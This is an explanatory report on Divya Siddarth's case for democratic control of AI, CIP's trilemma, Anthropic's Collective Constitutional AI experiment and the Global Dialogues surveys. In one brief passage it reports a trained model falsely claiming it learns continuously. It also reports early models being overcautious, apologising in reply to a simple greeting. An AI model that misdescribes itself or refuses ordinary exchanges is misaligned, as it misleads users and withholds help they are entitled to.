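# Divya Siddarth on democratic governance of AI and public input on values

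## Siddarth's case for collective control of AI

Divya Siddarth is a political economist and technologist who argues that the public should help decide how companies build artificial intelligence and what values it follows. She graduated from Stanford in 2018 with a degree in computational decision analysis. Since then she has worked in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, held positions at Oxford and Harvard, and led work on AI and democracy at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. She and Saffron Huang founded the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit. According to TIME's profile of the two founders, the problem they wanted to address was that building the most capable AI takes so much hardware, data and talent that only the richest technology companies, and start-ups allied with them, can compete. CIP still listed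 Siddarth as its executive director in September 2026, and she has been a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute since October 2024.

CIP uses "collective intelligence" to mean the processes and institutions through which a group sets shared goals and acts on them, such as markets and elections. Much of its work concerns public input, the views that an organisation gathers from the public to influence how an AI system is built, tested or governed. An alignment assembly, CIP's term, gathers such views on a particular question about AI and passes them to a body able to act on them. In 2023 one assembly supplied the rules Anthropic used to train an experimental model. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) lists the assemblies among new processes for the democratic governance of AI, alongside an OpenAI grant programme and a forum that Meta had announced.

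*Democratising AI* (2023) separates four things people mean by the phrase: wider use of AI, wider involvement in developing it, wider sharing of its profits, and wider control over decisions about it. Siddarth is mainly concerned with control, which can conflict with the other three, since a public with a real say might decide to restrict access.

### The diagnosis in "How AI Fails Us"

Siddarth set out the thinking behind this work in *How AI Fails Us* (2021), a paper with six co-authors, among them the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political philosopher Danielle Allen. Siddarth and colleagues criticise what they call "actually existing AI", and their objection is to a vision more than to a set of techniques. That vision, which they find in the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory, is to build autonomous machines that match people and then surpass them.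 They argue that pursuing this aim is unproductive and concentrates power in a small engineering elite. These two claims rest on different evidence, and one can be wrong even if the other is right.

The charge of unproductiveness is partly economic and partly theoretical. The economic argument is that engineers who take human performance as their benchmark will tend to build substitutes for workers and neglect machines that give workers new things to do. Siddarth and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on the labour share of output, which found that new tasks for workers roughly made up for the tasks that machines took over between 1947 and 1987. In the following decades machines took over tasks faster than new ones appeared, and productivity growth fell by half. Siddarth and colleagues concede that this automation drew on an older robotics tradition rather than the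 tools now called AI, which weakens the inference a good deal. The theoretical argument is that intelligence is social, because people solve problems through communication and shared memory, and that designers who aim at autonomy have therefore misunderstood what they are trying to build.

Recent results in mathematics count against that theoretical claim. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), frontier systems had become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems by December 2026. AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of them within a few months. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in the field. Siddarth and colleagues did allow for successes like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structure,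 which they praise because it worked where computers already outdid people and because its results contributed to a human enterprise, medicine. Mathematical research does not fit that exception. A few years ago models could not reliably multiply numbers, but they went on to match the best high-school competitors and then surpass professionals. A footnote in the 2021 paper calls this effort to surpass people skill by skill the least productive direction for research.

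A weaker form of the economic argument survives, because a proof does not in itself raise output per worker. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results in the 372 papers he was discussing that October, though he added that anyone who dwells on this misunderstands how mathematics comes to advance science and technology. He expects practical value to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding central to the work, which is close to what Siddarth and her co-authors wanted. Still, autonomous AI can plainly produce things of great value. It remains unclear whether putting the same effort into tools that extend what people can do would have spread the gains more widely.

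The charge about power does not depend on the mathematical result. If anything, a technology that works gives its owners more to control. Siddarth and colleagues base the charge on the goal itself, since a laboratory that measures success by how much a machine does unaided has reason to put more resources into the machine and involve fewer people. Their example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. By their account, Microsoft put $1 billion into its development in a single year, under a staff of about 150. They estimate that the Soviet planning agency Gosplan had roughly the same ratio of investment to employees in 1975. The comparison is loose, since OpenAI's staff answer to investors, customers and courts in ways that Gosplan's did not. But it illustrates their worry that planners far from the people they plan for cannot see what those people need, and so optimise for whatever narrow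 measure they have.

As an alternative, they propose "digital plurality", a variety of technologies that complement people and let them help set goals. Their main example is Taiwan, where civic hackers, and later the government, ran online platforms for public deliberation. More than half of the country's 24 million citizens have taken part.

### The trilemma

The founding white paper of the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) extends the diagnosis from AI to any technology likely to alter society significantly, such as birth control or the internet. CIP says people want three goods from the governance of such technology: progress in its capabilities, public participation, and safety from disproportionate risks. It describes three ways existing approaches fail, each by giving up one of these goods, and calls this the transformative technology trilemma.

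Capitalist acceleration gives up safety. Its adherents trust profit and free markets to drive technology forward, and people participate as consumers and investors. CIP imagines a growing number of venture-funded AI and biotechnology start-ups that optimise for growth. It credits this approach with decentralising decisions and providing necessary investment in advances such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR. But a start-up might use CRISPR to edit pathogens, with little public oversight to stop it.

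Authoritarian technocracy gives up participation, on the view that only a few trusted bodies can safely develop dangerous technology. One example from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is the Chinese government's strict monitoring and control in response to Covid. CIP's case for this approach is that such governments understand and avoid risk, and may find it easier to coordinate against a pandemic. The drawbacks it lists are the injustice of autocracy, the failures of central planning, and the loss of legitimacy that showed in the protests against the zero-Covid policy. Published versions of the white paper differ on what technocracy trades participation for. The contents page of the PDF has "for progress", while the heading in the body of the PDF and in the web version has "for safety". Only safety fits the examples, so the contents page is probably a mistake.

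Shared stagnation sacrifices progress. It combines distrust of technology with a desire for direct democracy and local production. Its tools range from regulation and antitrust, the direction CIP saw in recent European Union policy, to calls for degrowth. The benefit is shared power, for instance through measures that protect privacy or distribute wealth. The drawback is too little investment in areas such as nuclear power, public health and new drugs.

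CIP's trilemma is weaker than the usual kind, in which one can have only two of three goods. CIP writes that rival camps "implicitly or explicitly assume" the need for large trade-offs, and it proposes a fourth path that pursues all three goods at once. Where a trade-off proves necessary, it wants people to settle it by looking at outcomes and public preferences. This position is easier to defend than a claim that having all three is impossible, but it depends on the camps really holding the assumptions that CIP attributes to them.

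CIP's other example of technocracy is the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which it says "advocates for total global surveillance". This overstates the philosopher Nick Bostrom's position. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make devastation extremely likely unless the world acquires far stronger preventive policing and global governance. He leaves open whether this is true. He thinks the analysis gives a reason for more surveillance, but one that other reasons might outweigh, and he offers "no judgment about the overall balance". CIP has turned this conditional argument into a recommendation, though Bostrom does write that a general defence against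 such inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

### Four premises and the objections to them

Together, Siddarth's writings and talks make an argument with four premises: few people now decide how transformative technology develops, those people have narrow information and values, people can build better processes for making collective decisions, and those processes need not reduce safety or speed.

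Hardly anyone disputes the premise that few people decide, at least at the leading laboratories, but people disagree about whether it calls for anything new. In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) raises five objections to broader and deeper public participation in governing AI: there is no demand for legitimacy that it would meet, it overlaps with existing institutions, it uses resources in a way that leads to injustice, it is morally short-sighted, and it is the wrong response to the injustices that prompt the call for it. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) explains the legitimacy objection. Participation takes resources, so it needs a justification, which exists where a power coerces people, affects their lives pervasively or involves them in a system of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks that AI does none of these things by itself, and that where an AI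 system does coerce, as in a court, the coercion existed before the system was introduced.

Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that hospitals, banks and courts have adopted AI so thoroughly that nobody in a modern society can opt out of it, and that this is coercion in a broader sense. Their argument gives the public a claim to control AI but leaves open how the public should exercise that control. Nobody can easily opt out of electricity or banking either, and most countries govern those through regulators and courts. Himmelreich himself proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and *Power to the People?* (2022) likewise reserves for law and democratic institutions the decisions that need the strongest legitimacy. CIP replies that those institutions have not kept up, and that governments have made little progress even in regulating social media platforms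 that are decades old. That is a fair point, but it supports repairing governments at least as much as convening assemblies.

Siddarth gives concrete examples of how narrow the group in charge of AI is. In her 2025 talk *AI + Democracy*, she described one from India, where the law restricts prenatal ultrasound because some families abort girls. She said language models now make it easy to get round the restriction, and nobody notices because almost all testing happens in a small part of the world. But the wider public can also be narrow, and it may have the numbers to impose its views. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Andy Masley shares the fear that AI will concentrate power but sees "ominous implications" in the loose demand that it be democratic. If a majority chose the values of every AI model, people with a minority religion or unpopular politics might do worse than under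 an indifferent company. Siddarth would use public input to find out where people differ, and then let different places have different policies. Finding these differences is one purpose of the Global Dialogues, CIP's international survey. Letting policies vary works better between countries than within one, where neighbours who disagree may rely on the same model.

CIP acknowledges that whether people can build better collective processes is an empirical question, and that many mechanisms promising in theory lack the data to show how well they work. In All Tech Is Human's *Divya Siddarth profile interview*, Siddarth said her field must "prove repeatedly that collective intelligence produces better outcomes than closed development". Himmelreich's point about resources applies here, since deliberation takes time and Siddarth herself remarks that people "don't love participating in stuff". Her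 remedy is to reduce the effort with software that summarises arguments and identifies statements on which opposing groups agree. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, treat eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions. They accept that democratising AI may well have drawbacks, and warn only against dismissing it too early and for bad reasons.

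The premise about safety and speed has the least support. Bostrom imagines a biology laboratory that publishes a result, and a blogger who then explains how anyone could use it for mass destruction. There might be only hours to respond, too little time for an assembly to meet. A defender of CIP can say that the public need not decide during the emergency if it has already settled who may act and within what limits. Bostrom sketches a surveillance system that would run only with the permission of several independent stakeholders. That may be right, but the case for the fourth path needs an example of a public process that governed a dangerous technology without making it slower or less safe, and the white paper contains none.

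### Two remedies

CIP's first remedy is what it calls value elicitation, which means finding out what a group believes and wants and combining the answers. In its white paper, CIP treats voting for representatives as too crude for this and lists more precise methods. Under quadratic voting, a person can cast several votes on the issue they care about most, at a price that rises with the square of the number of votes. Under liquid democracy, a voter can hand their vote to someone they trust, who can pass it on again. CIP also points to Polis, open-source software on which participants vote on one another's short statements. Organisers in Taiwan used it to find proposals with broad agreement and built legislation on them. One of CIP's first projects was a citizens' assembly on when and how companies should deploy language models.

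CIP adds that knowing what people want is not enough unless some institution will carry it out, so its second remedy is to change the organisations that build technology. Most new technology comes from start-ups funded by venture capital. CIP thinks this form suits fast-growing businesses with few assets and little accountability, but is dangerous for anything on which a whole society depends. Its first pilot was to be a "CI corporation" with capped returns, meaning that investors could earn only up to a fixed limit. The white paper does not specify the limit or settle who would govern the company. The governance question matters because a cap changes who gets the money without necessarily changing who makes the decisions. The paper also suggests electing a company's board democratically or giving one board seat to a collective process, either of which would do more to change who decides.

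Maas and Moreno Inglés would push CIP toward those stronger ideas. They use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder of participation", which ranks merely consulting citizens as tokenism and counts only a share in the decision as citizen power. They argue that to reach the upper rungs, participants need legal backing, the possibility of refusing a system altogether, and perhaps different ownership of AI companies.

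### Three jobs of democracy

In her 2025 talk, Siddarth described three purposes of democracy. The first is to reconcile values, because people want incompatible things and need a fair and legitimate way to decide what to do. The second is to gather dispersed information, since no centre of power can know everything it needs to. She likens this argument to Friedrich Hayek's case for markets over central planning. The third, which she thinks might be the most important, is to constrain concentrated power. Such power can be efficient and quick, but people often don't notice that it needs limits until it is too late to impose them.

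Siddarth doubts that public input does much by itself to constrain anyone, but she hopes that reconciling values and gathering information will supply good reasons for constraint. A process has reconciled values if people who disagreed accept the result as fair, and it has gathered information if the decision-makers learn something they did not know. It has constrained power only if a company or government did something that it would not otherwise have done and was not free to refuse.

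## Training a language model on rules written by the public

In 2023 Anthropic and CIP asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained one model, the Public model, on the resulting rules and another, the Standard model, on its own rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024), which Siddarth wrote with six co-authors, describes the Public model as, to the researchers' knowledge, the first language model fine-tuned on principles gathered from the public. Both models are long obsolete, but they differed only in their rules, so the researchers' comparison of the two can show what the public's rules changed.

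### Constitutional AI

Developers commonly shape a chatbot's behaviour by paying people to compare pairs of its answers, then training the model towards the answers they preferred. The values behind these preferences remain implicit in thousands of separate choices. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI to replace much of this comparison with a written list of principles, the constitution. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) divide the method into two stages. First, the model learns from answers rewritten to fit excerpts from the constitution. Then another model picks which of two answers to a prompt better fits a principle, and these choices guide further training.

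Anthropic's own constitution had 58 principles at the time, which its employees had drawn up from sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) explains in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that it chose the method because written principles steer a model directly and are easier for the public to understand and influence.

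### Who took part and what they wrote

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults, meant to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The researchers could not balance the sample by race with the company's tools. They used two screening questions to admit only people who had recently read news about generative AI and had discussed it with friends or family, because unscreened participants in pilots had been confused and sent in off-topic text. Huang and colleagues expected the screening to cause little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screening required more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample probably leaned towards people interested in AI.

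The instructions told participants that by voting they would "play a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab", but Anthropic kept its staff-written constitution for the Claude it sold to customers.

Participants used Polis, a tool designed to combine the openness of a focus group with the scale of a survey (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). They voted on one another's statements by choosing agree, disagree or pass, and had to cast 30 votes before adding statements of their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 34 votes per person.

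The organisers had started the process with 21 seed statements as examples of suitable rules, including seven from Anthropic's constitution. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that the seeds made a material difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. However, comparing the seeds with the final public constitution suggests a larger effect. At least nine of the 21 reappear there, some almost word for word and others merged with similar submissions, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic's October 2023 blog post *Collective Constitutional AI* quotes one of the five, a principle on human rights and equality, as an example of the public's principles matching the company's. Participants showed real agreement with these statements by voting for them, but did not come up with them.

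CIP moderated the submissions without Anthropic and cut them to 275. It removed statements that were hateful, unintelligible, duplicate or irrelevant, and rewrote others so they could be kept. It also removed statements that a constitution could not put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. One participant wanted to keep AI away from people with criminal records, but a constitution of this kind covers only what the model writes. Participants could influence how the chatbot answered, but not who got access to it or how the company behaved.

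### From votes to principles

To find groups of like-minded people, Polis records each vote as +1, −1 or 0 and fills the gaps with the average vote on that statement. With 34 votes per person and 275 statements, most of the entries were gaps. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then reduces the votes to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together, and a clustering algorithm divides the map into between two and five groups. In this case it found two. Anthropic's published diagram shows 708 members in one and 386 in the other, which adds up to more than the 1,002 participants because the diagram uses the data from before the researchers removed invalid entries.

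The researchers ranked statements by group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies together the estimated share of each opinion group that agrees. For a statement s and groups g:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all groups g

Polis estimates each share as (1 + the number in the group who agreed) ÷ (2 + the number in the group who voted). The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half when nobody has voted and affect it less as more people vote. A score near 1 means nearly everyone in every group agrees, and a score near 0 means almost nobody in at least one group does.

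To decide how many statements to keep, the researchers counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, found 95, and took the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas. That put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. The median was 0.70, so somewhat fewer than half of the statements got in. The researchers matched the length of Anthropic's document because they did not know whether training would work with a very different one, not because they had a view about how much agreement a rule needs. The 275 surviving statements received at most about 139 votes each on average, split between two groups, so a statement just above the cut-off may not have been more popular than one just below it.

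Three people then merged statements that made the same point. An idea that many participants submitted counted once, whereas the word "harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic was later unsure about this decision, since keeping the duplicates would in some sense have reflected majority opinion better.

Finally, the researchers turned each statement into an instruction for choosing between answers. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", which CIP expanded to "The AI should never sexually harass users". In the final constitution, this became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". The new wording replaced a flat ban with a comparison, based on how users see the response rather than what the model does. The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but the format required some change to every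 rule.

### Was it majority rule?

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares AI alignment with how judges decide cases and argues that the public constitution came from a majoritarian process. According to Caputo, the researchers included whatever most voters supported on each statement and set aside minority views.

An invented example shows why this description of the scoring is wrong. Suppose one opinion group contains 80% of the voters and the other 20%. If 98% of the large group and 40% of the small one support a statement, it has the support of 86.4% of all voters. Its score is 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.392, so the researchers would drop it. If 86% of each group, and therefore of all voters, support a second statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74, and they would keep it. A simple vote count would rank the first statement slightly higher.

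With two groups, a statement can reach 0.723 only if at least 72.3% of each group supports it, because neither group's share can exceed 1. However large one group is, it cannot pass a rule that most of the other opposes. The Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, says this is deliberate, so that a small group can keep a statement from scoring well if it is united.

Part of Caputo's complaint still holds. The small group can keep a rule out but cannot put one in, and only groups that the software detects have this veto. If a religious minority makes up a tenth of each opinion group, and all its members oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and goes into the constitution. The Computational Democracy Project accepts on its *Opinion Group* page that there is no one right way to detect such groups, so who gets a veto depends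 partly on a technical choice. Caputo also objects that the chosen principles govern the model for everybody, including users who disagree with them, and no scoring method can resolve that objection.

### The two constitutions

The finished public constitution had 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints it alongside the company's 58 principles and estimates that the two overlap by roughly 50% in concepts and values. The public's version has more about objectivity and impartiality, and more than half of its principles encourage good behavior, while Anthropic's focus on preventing bad behavior. It also includes a principle favoring answers that are accessible to people with disabilities. The public thus supplied a concern that Anthropic's staff had not written down, which is the experiment's clearest example of what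 Siddarth calls gathering dispersed information.

The public constitution also lacks some of Anthropic's principles. It has no rule against the model posing as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, no preference for answers suitable for children, and no equivalent of Anthropic's four principles on people from non-Western or poorer countries. Yet the seed statements included one about professional advice and another about non-Western perspectives. Anthropic's last fifteen principles deal almost entirely with threats to humanity and with an AI's own desires, power and identity, which only a handful of the public's rules address. A company that replaced its constitution with the public's would have gained a rule on disability but lost a good deal of specialist caution and some protection for people outside the United States.

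### The two models

Anthropic trained both models with the same data, settings, prompts and random seeds, changing only the constitution. The models were equally capable. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and language understanding, the Public model scored 72.3% and the Standard model 72.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test measures how often a model falls back on a stereotype when a question leaves out the information needed to answer it. The Public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions tested, especially on disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain the result for disability. Anthropic calls the overall difference "clear but small". Since there was only one model for each constitution, the experiment cannot show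 how much the gap would vary between training runs.

OpinionQA compares a model's answers to opinion polls with those of different groups of Americans. The Public model scored 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the Standard model for every group from very conservative to very liberal, so it was not taking a side. Huang and colleagues think it scored lower because it declined to give an opinion more often, probably due to the rules on impartiality, while people answering polls seldom decline. A model trained on rules from a representative sample therefore gave answers less like the public's own. This makes sense if people want an impartial chatbot more than one that shares their views.

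Human raters also chatted with two models at a time and picked the response they preferred. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. For helpfulness, the Public model scored 6 and the Standard model 8, a difference well within the margin of error.

On harm, the Public model scored 0 and the Standard model scored 22, but the published accounts of this result conflict. Huang and colleagues label the scores "harmfulness" in their table, which would make the Standard model worse, and "harmlessness" in their text, which would make it better. They then conclude that people found the Standard model slightly more helpful, although they measured helpfulness separately. They call the difference barely statistically significant, while Anthropic's post reports no significant difference. On the usual Elo scale, a 22-point gap means that raters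 would prefer one model to the other about 53% of the time, so the difference is small whichever model it favors.

### Did the model follow its rules?

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measured whether the Public model followed its constitution. Their direct evidence is example answers to prompts that two of them wrote to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it was not, while the Standard model said it had no view. When asked for a very scary story about death, the Public model declined, which fits a rule favouring the least scary response, and the Standard model began to write one.

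Other examples are less reassuring. The researchers asked each model whether it agreed with a public rule against giving information without high confidence that it is valid. They count the Public model's reply as agreement, and the part they quote in the main text endorses accuracy. But the full reply, in an appendix, also warns that withholding or qualifying information because of low confidence could limit transparency, which is an argument against the rule. Asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied that it was designed to learn continuously and grew smarter with more data. The Standard model correctly replied that its knowledge did not change with new experiences. The researchers trace the Public model's answer to a rule favouring responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". If they are right, that rule led the model to mislead people about itself,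 despite several other rules about honesty.

The constitution had no way to settle such conflicts. The researchers chose each principle independently, gave all the principles equal weight and left any trade-offs to the model. Caputo proposes adding higher-order principles that would set priorities among values and protect minority rights. He also suggests asking participants to judge specific cases as well as general rules. Specific cases would have helped here, because people who agree that a chatbot should be honest may still disagree about what it should tell a frightened patient.

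The training prompts were another weakness. Anthropic used the same set for both models, and it was meant to provoke harmful answers. A rule about creativity or disability might seldom have affected how a model responded to them. Anthropic calls this "likely a mistake" that it noticed too late to correct. The choice of prompts may have made the public's rules look less influential than they could have been.

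Much of the models' behaviour did not depend on either constitution. Both models learned to be helpful from the same human ratings. Early versions were so cautious that they answered "hey" by apologising for their harmful earlier responses, and Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness data. Participants did not vote on this weighting, which the researchers found mattered far more than they had expected. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of citizen deliberation, similarly objects that a constitution informs only part of one stage of training and that the public has to accept everything else as it is.

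The institute also argues that the organisers did not give participants enough context, and cites submissions such as "AI should be more convenient". The final constitution included that idea, along with rules favouring the "most acceptable" and "most worthwhile" response. Such rules give a model very little guidance. Huang and colleagues accept that they could have shown people examples of a model's behaviour and let them discuss the rules with one another. Anthropic called the exercise "online deliberation", but participants only submitted statements and voted.

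### The questions the filter removed

Huang and colleagues report low polarisation and suggest that public participation might transcend partisan divides. They measured the polarisation of a statement as 1 minus the gap between the shares of voters who agreed and disagreed, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median score was 0.25. But the index does not account for opinion groups. In the invented example above, if nobody passed, the statement that 60% of the smaller group rejected would score 0.27, close to the median.

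The filter also accounts for some of the agreement in the final constitution. Two of the seed statements conflicted, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare. The opinion groups split over them, both scored too low, and the constitution doesn't address the question. The model still has to respond when a user asks about vaccine mandates or gun control, and its response will depend on its other rules and training. Leaving the dispute out of the constitution therefore leaves it to the developer or to chance. The first job Siddarth gives democracy is to reconcile people who want incompatible things, but the method dropped this disagreement after identifying it.

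Beltoft and colleagues want to keep disagreements of this kind in the constitution. They propose this for national, publicly run AI models, with Denmark as their example. A deliberative body would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves the matter open until the model is in use. A contested provision would have a main version and one or more minority versions of equal standing, with a record of who proposed each and why. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement persisted after informed discussion, belonged to an identifiable constituency and concerned values more than facts. The researchers who ran the 2023 experiment could not have applied this test to the dispute over liberty, because they chose not to break down the votes by demographic group and their participants never discussed the question.

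Beltoft and colleagues list some ways a model could handle a recorded disagreement. It could present the range of reasonable positions, follow the main version unless a particular setting calls for another, or refer the matter to a person. They did not train a model to try any of these. They simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50 to see how much sabotage the process could withstand. When developers held half of the seats, the process held up until more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful rules. When three quarters or more of citizens acted in bad faith, developers needed about 75% of the seats to keep the constitution sound, which Beltoft and colleagues admit would reduce the citizens' real power. The simulation also assumed that every developer was honest, so it left out the danger that worries Siddarth most, which is that the people building the technology may be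 the ones who need constraining.

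## What the Global Dialogues surveys found

Global Dialogues extends CIP's work on public input beyond Americans to people around the world. Each round surveys about 1,000 people on how they use AI, whether they trust it and what they want from it. CIP launched it publicly at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and had completed eight rounds by early 2026. Outside organisations, including AI companies and governments, can submit questions.

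### How a round works

CIP writes the questions, the research company Prolific recruits participants from its online panel, and the session takes place on Remesh, a platform for conversations among large groups. Writing for Prolific, Banks (2025) describes the recruitment in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*. Prolific groups countries into regions and gives each region a share of the sample equal to its share of the world's population. Where Prolific has many members, it also balances the sample by sex and country. Where it has few, anyone in the region can join until the quota is full, so one or two countries may supply all of a region's participants.

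Participants spend about half an hour on the session, in one of seven languages. Some questions offer fixed choices. Others ask for a written answer, which Remesh translates and shows to other participants, who vote on it. Because nobody could read a thousand answers, an algorithm uses the votes cast to predict how widely the group would agree with each answer, then ranks the answers by predicted agreement.

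*Democracy and AI*, CIP's review of 2025, claims that the dialogues bring out "considered judgments after exposure to tradeoffs, disagreement, and collective reasoning". That description is generous, because the steps that CIP and Prolific describe do not include replying to one another, hearing from experts or revising a first answer. Participants do read and vote on strangers' answers, which is more than an ordinary poll asks. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) treats a dialogue of this sort as the first stage of a longer process, in which experts and the public revised a draft policy before a final vote. The best-known Global Dialogues results are percentages from fixed questions and are best read as survey answers.

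### Findings from 2025

*How the World Lives with AI*, CIP's summary of its index of the year's results, reports that 55% of people trust AI chatbots and about 34% trust AI companies. It concludes that people trust the tools but distrust the firms that build them. But the two questions were worded differently. Participants rated how far they trusted chatbots to act in their best interests and AI companies to do what is right, according to CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. Part of the gap may come from this wording, since someone can believe that a carmaker cheats on emissions tests and still trust the car.

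After using AI, 44.5% of respondents felt more sure of their beliefs and 4.8% felt less sure. CIP takes this as a sign that AI reinforces beliefs more powerfully than social media does. But these answers are self-reported, and becoming more certain does no harm if the chatbot supplied good evidence. About one in seven respondents had a friend whose experiences with AI seemed to distort reality. That figure overstates how common such episodes are, because each person affected has many friends.

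Two thirds of participants used AI for emotional support at least once a month, including 43% who did so at least weekly and 15% daily. One in five would rely on it even knowing it wasn't "genuine". Just over half (54%) found AI companions acceptable for lonely people, 17% accepted AI romantic partners, and 11% would consider one themselves.

CIP also writes that one in three people believe their AI might be conscious. The nearest figure in its summary is the 36.3% who had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious, which includes people who only felt understood. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, quotes one participant's remark that the chatbot "understood exactly what I meant" and made good suggestions. Thirty-four people agreed with the remark, but they could do so without thinking the chatbot was conscious. In round 4, three in ten had at some point thought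 their chatbot might be self-aware, though having had that thought doesn't mean they believed it.

People were stricter about children. While 80.7% saw AI as a valuable educational tool, 87.4% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it, and 73.1% wanted to actively discourage attachment. Parents were nonetheless more likely than non-parents to use AI companions themselves (54.5% versus 42.2%).

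Three quarters of employees said they were expected to use AI at work at least weekly. Fifty-five percent of respondents thought AI would make good jobs harder to find and 28% thought it would make them easier to find, yet 53% expected AI to improve their community's well-being and 23% expected it to do harm. CIP also says that the more people use AI, the more they fear its effect on the economy, but the percentages in its summary don't support this because none of them compares heavy users with light ones.

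### Conflicting figures

CIP has published two conflicting versions of one result. In the index, 58% of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agree that AI could make better decisions on their behalf. CIP's *Democracy and AI* instead gives 58% as the share who agree that AI could make better decisions, which is almost certainly a mistake. Slachmuijlder's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* (2025) reports that in round 4, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, 28% trusted elected officials to do so, and 38% thought AI could make better decisions. CIP's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports 38% again for the question about decisions in round 6.

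The index is also imprecise about the 58%, which in round 4 was simply the share of participants who trusted chatbots. To find out how many trusted chatbots *more* than officials, CIP would have to compare each person's two answers. The published totals are consistent with anywhere from 30% of participants trusting only chatbots, if everyone who trusted officials also trusted chatbots, to 58%, if nobody trusted both. CIP is further off in its snapshot, where it claims that the global public "consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions, though fewer than two in five agreed.

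The reported totals also differ. The index gives seven rounds and more than 6,000 people, while *Democracy and AI* gives six rounds and over 10,000. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield, 2026), CIP's own audit of the samples, lists between 971 and 1,280 participants per round, which adds up to 6,500 for the first six rounds and 7,522 for all seven. These counts support the figure of more than 6,000, but 10,000 is too high unless CIP was counting people from other projects.

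### Sharing the wealth from AI

CIP ran the eighth round in February 2026 with the Windfall Trust, an organisation concerned with how to share the economic gains from AI. CIP's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports 1,041 participants in 64 countries. A count of 1,023 people in 62 countries has also circulated, and CIP used 904 participants to score the round for representativeness. The counts may differ because of different rules for dropping incomplete responses.

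Asked to choose between two futures in which AI handles most tasks, 52% of participants chose a society with guaranteed jobs, shorter hours and better conditions, and 39% chose one with a guaranteed income. Those who chose jobs wrote about purpose and social contact. Only 26.6% of participants thought their current job was good by their own definition, so the preference for jobs was not a defense of the work they had.

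CIP reports sharp cultural differences in the reasons people gave. One participant wrote that a guaranteed income could lead to dullness, violence and a loss of meaning, and 74% of people in Western Asia agreed, compared with 10% of Buddhists. Such contrasts call for caution because CIP compares a region with a religion and chooses the groups that are furthest apart. Round 4 had 230 population segments for about 1,050 people, and with that many small groups, some will differ widely by chance.

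When asked why people should share in AI's benefits, 46% of respondents said that AI draws on shared human knowledge, 32% wanted compensation for lost jobs, and 13% thought companies owed people for training on their data. For their own community, 57% wanted the benefits shared as free public services and 10% wanted cash. But from a global AI fund, 67% wanted cash sent straight to people and 9% wanted government grants or better services. CIP suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to deliver them, and 56% did distrust their government. Another, simpler explanation is that a global fund can send money far more easily than it can run a local clinic.

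### What the sample can bear

For a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error on a percentage near 50 is about 98/√n points, or 3 points with 1,000 people. A round of that size spread over 70 countries has about 14 people in each, and the margin for a single country is 26 points, so an evenly divided country could easily appear to be 70% in favour of something.

Even the 3-point margin assumes random selection, and CIP recruits volunteers from an online panel. Hadfield measures how far the result departs from the world's population with this index:

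GRI = 1 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

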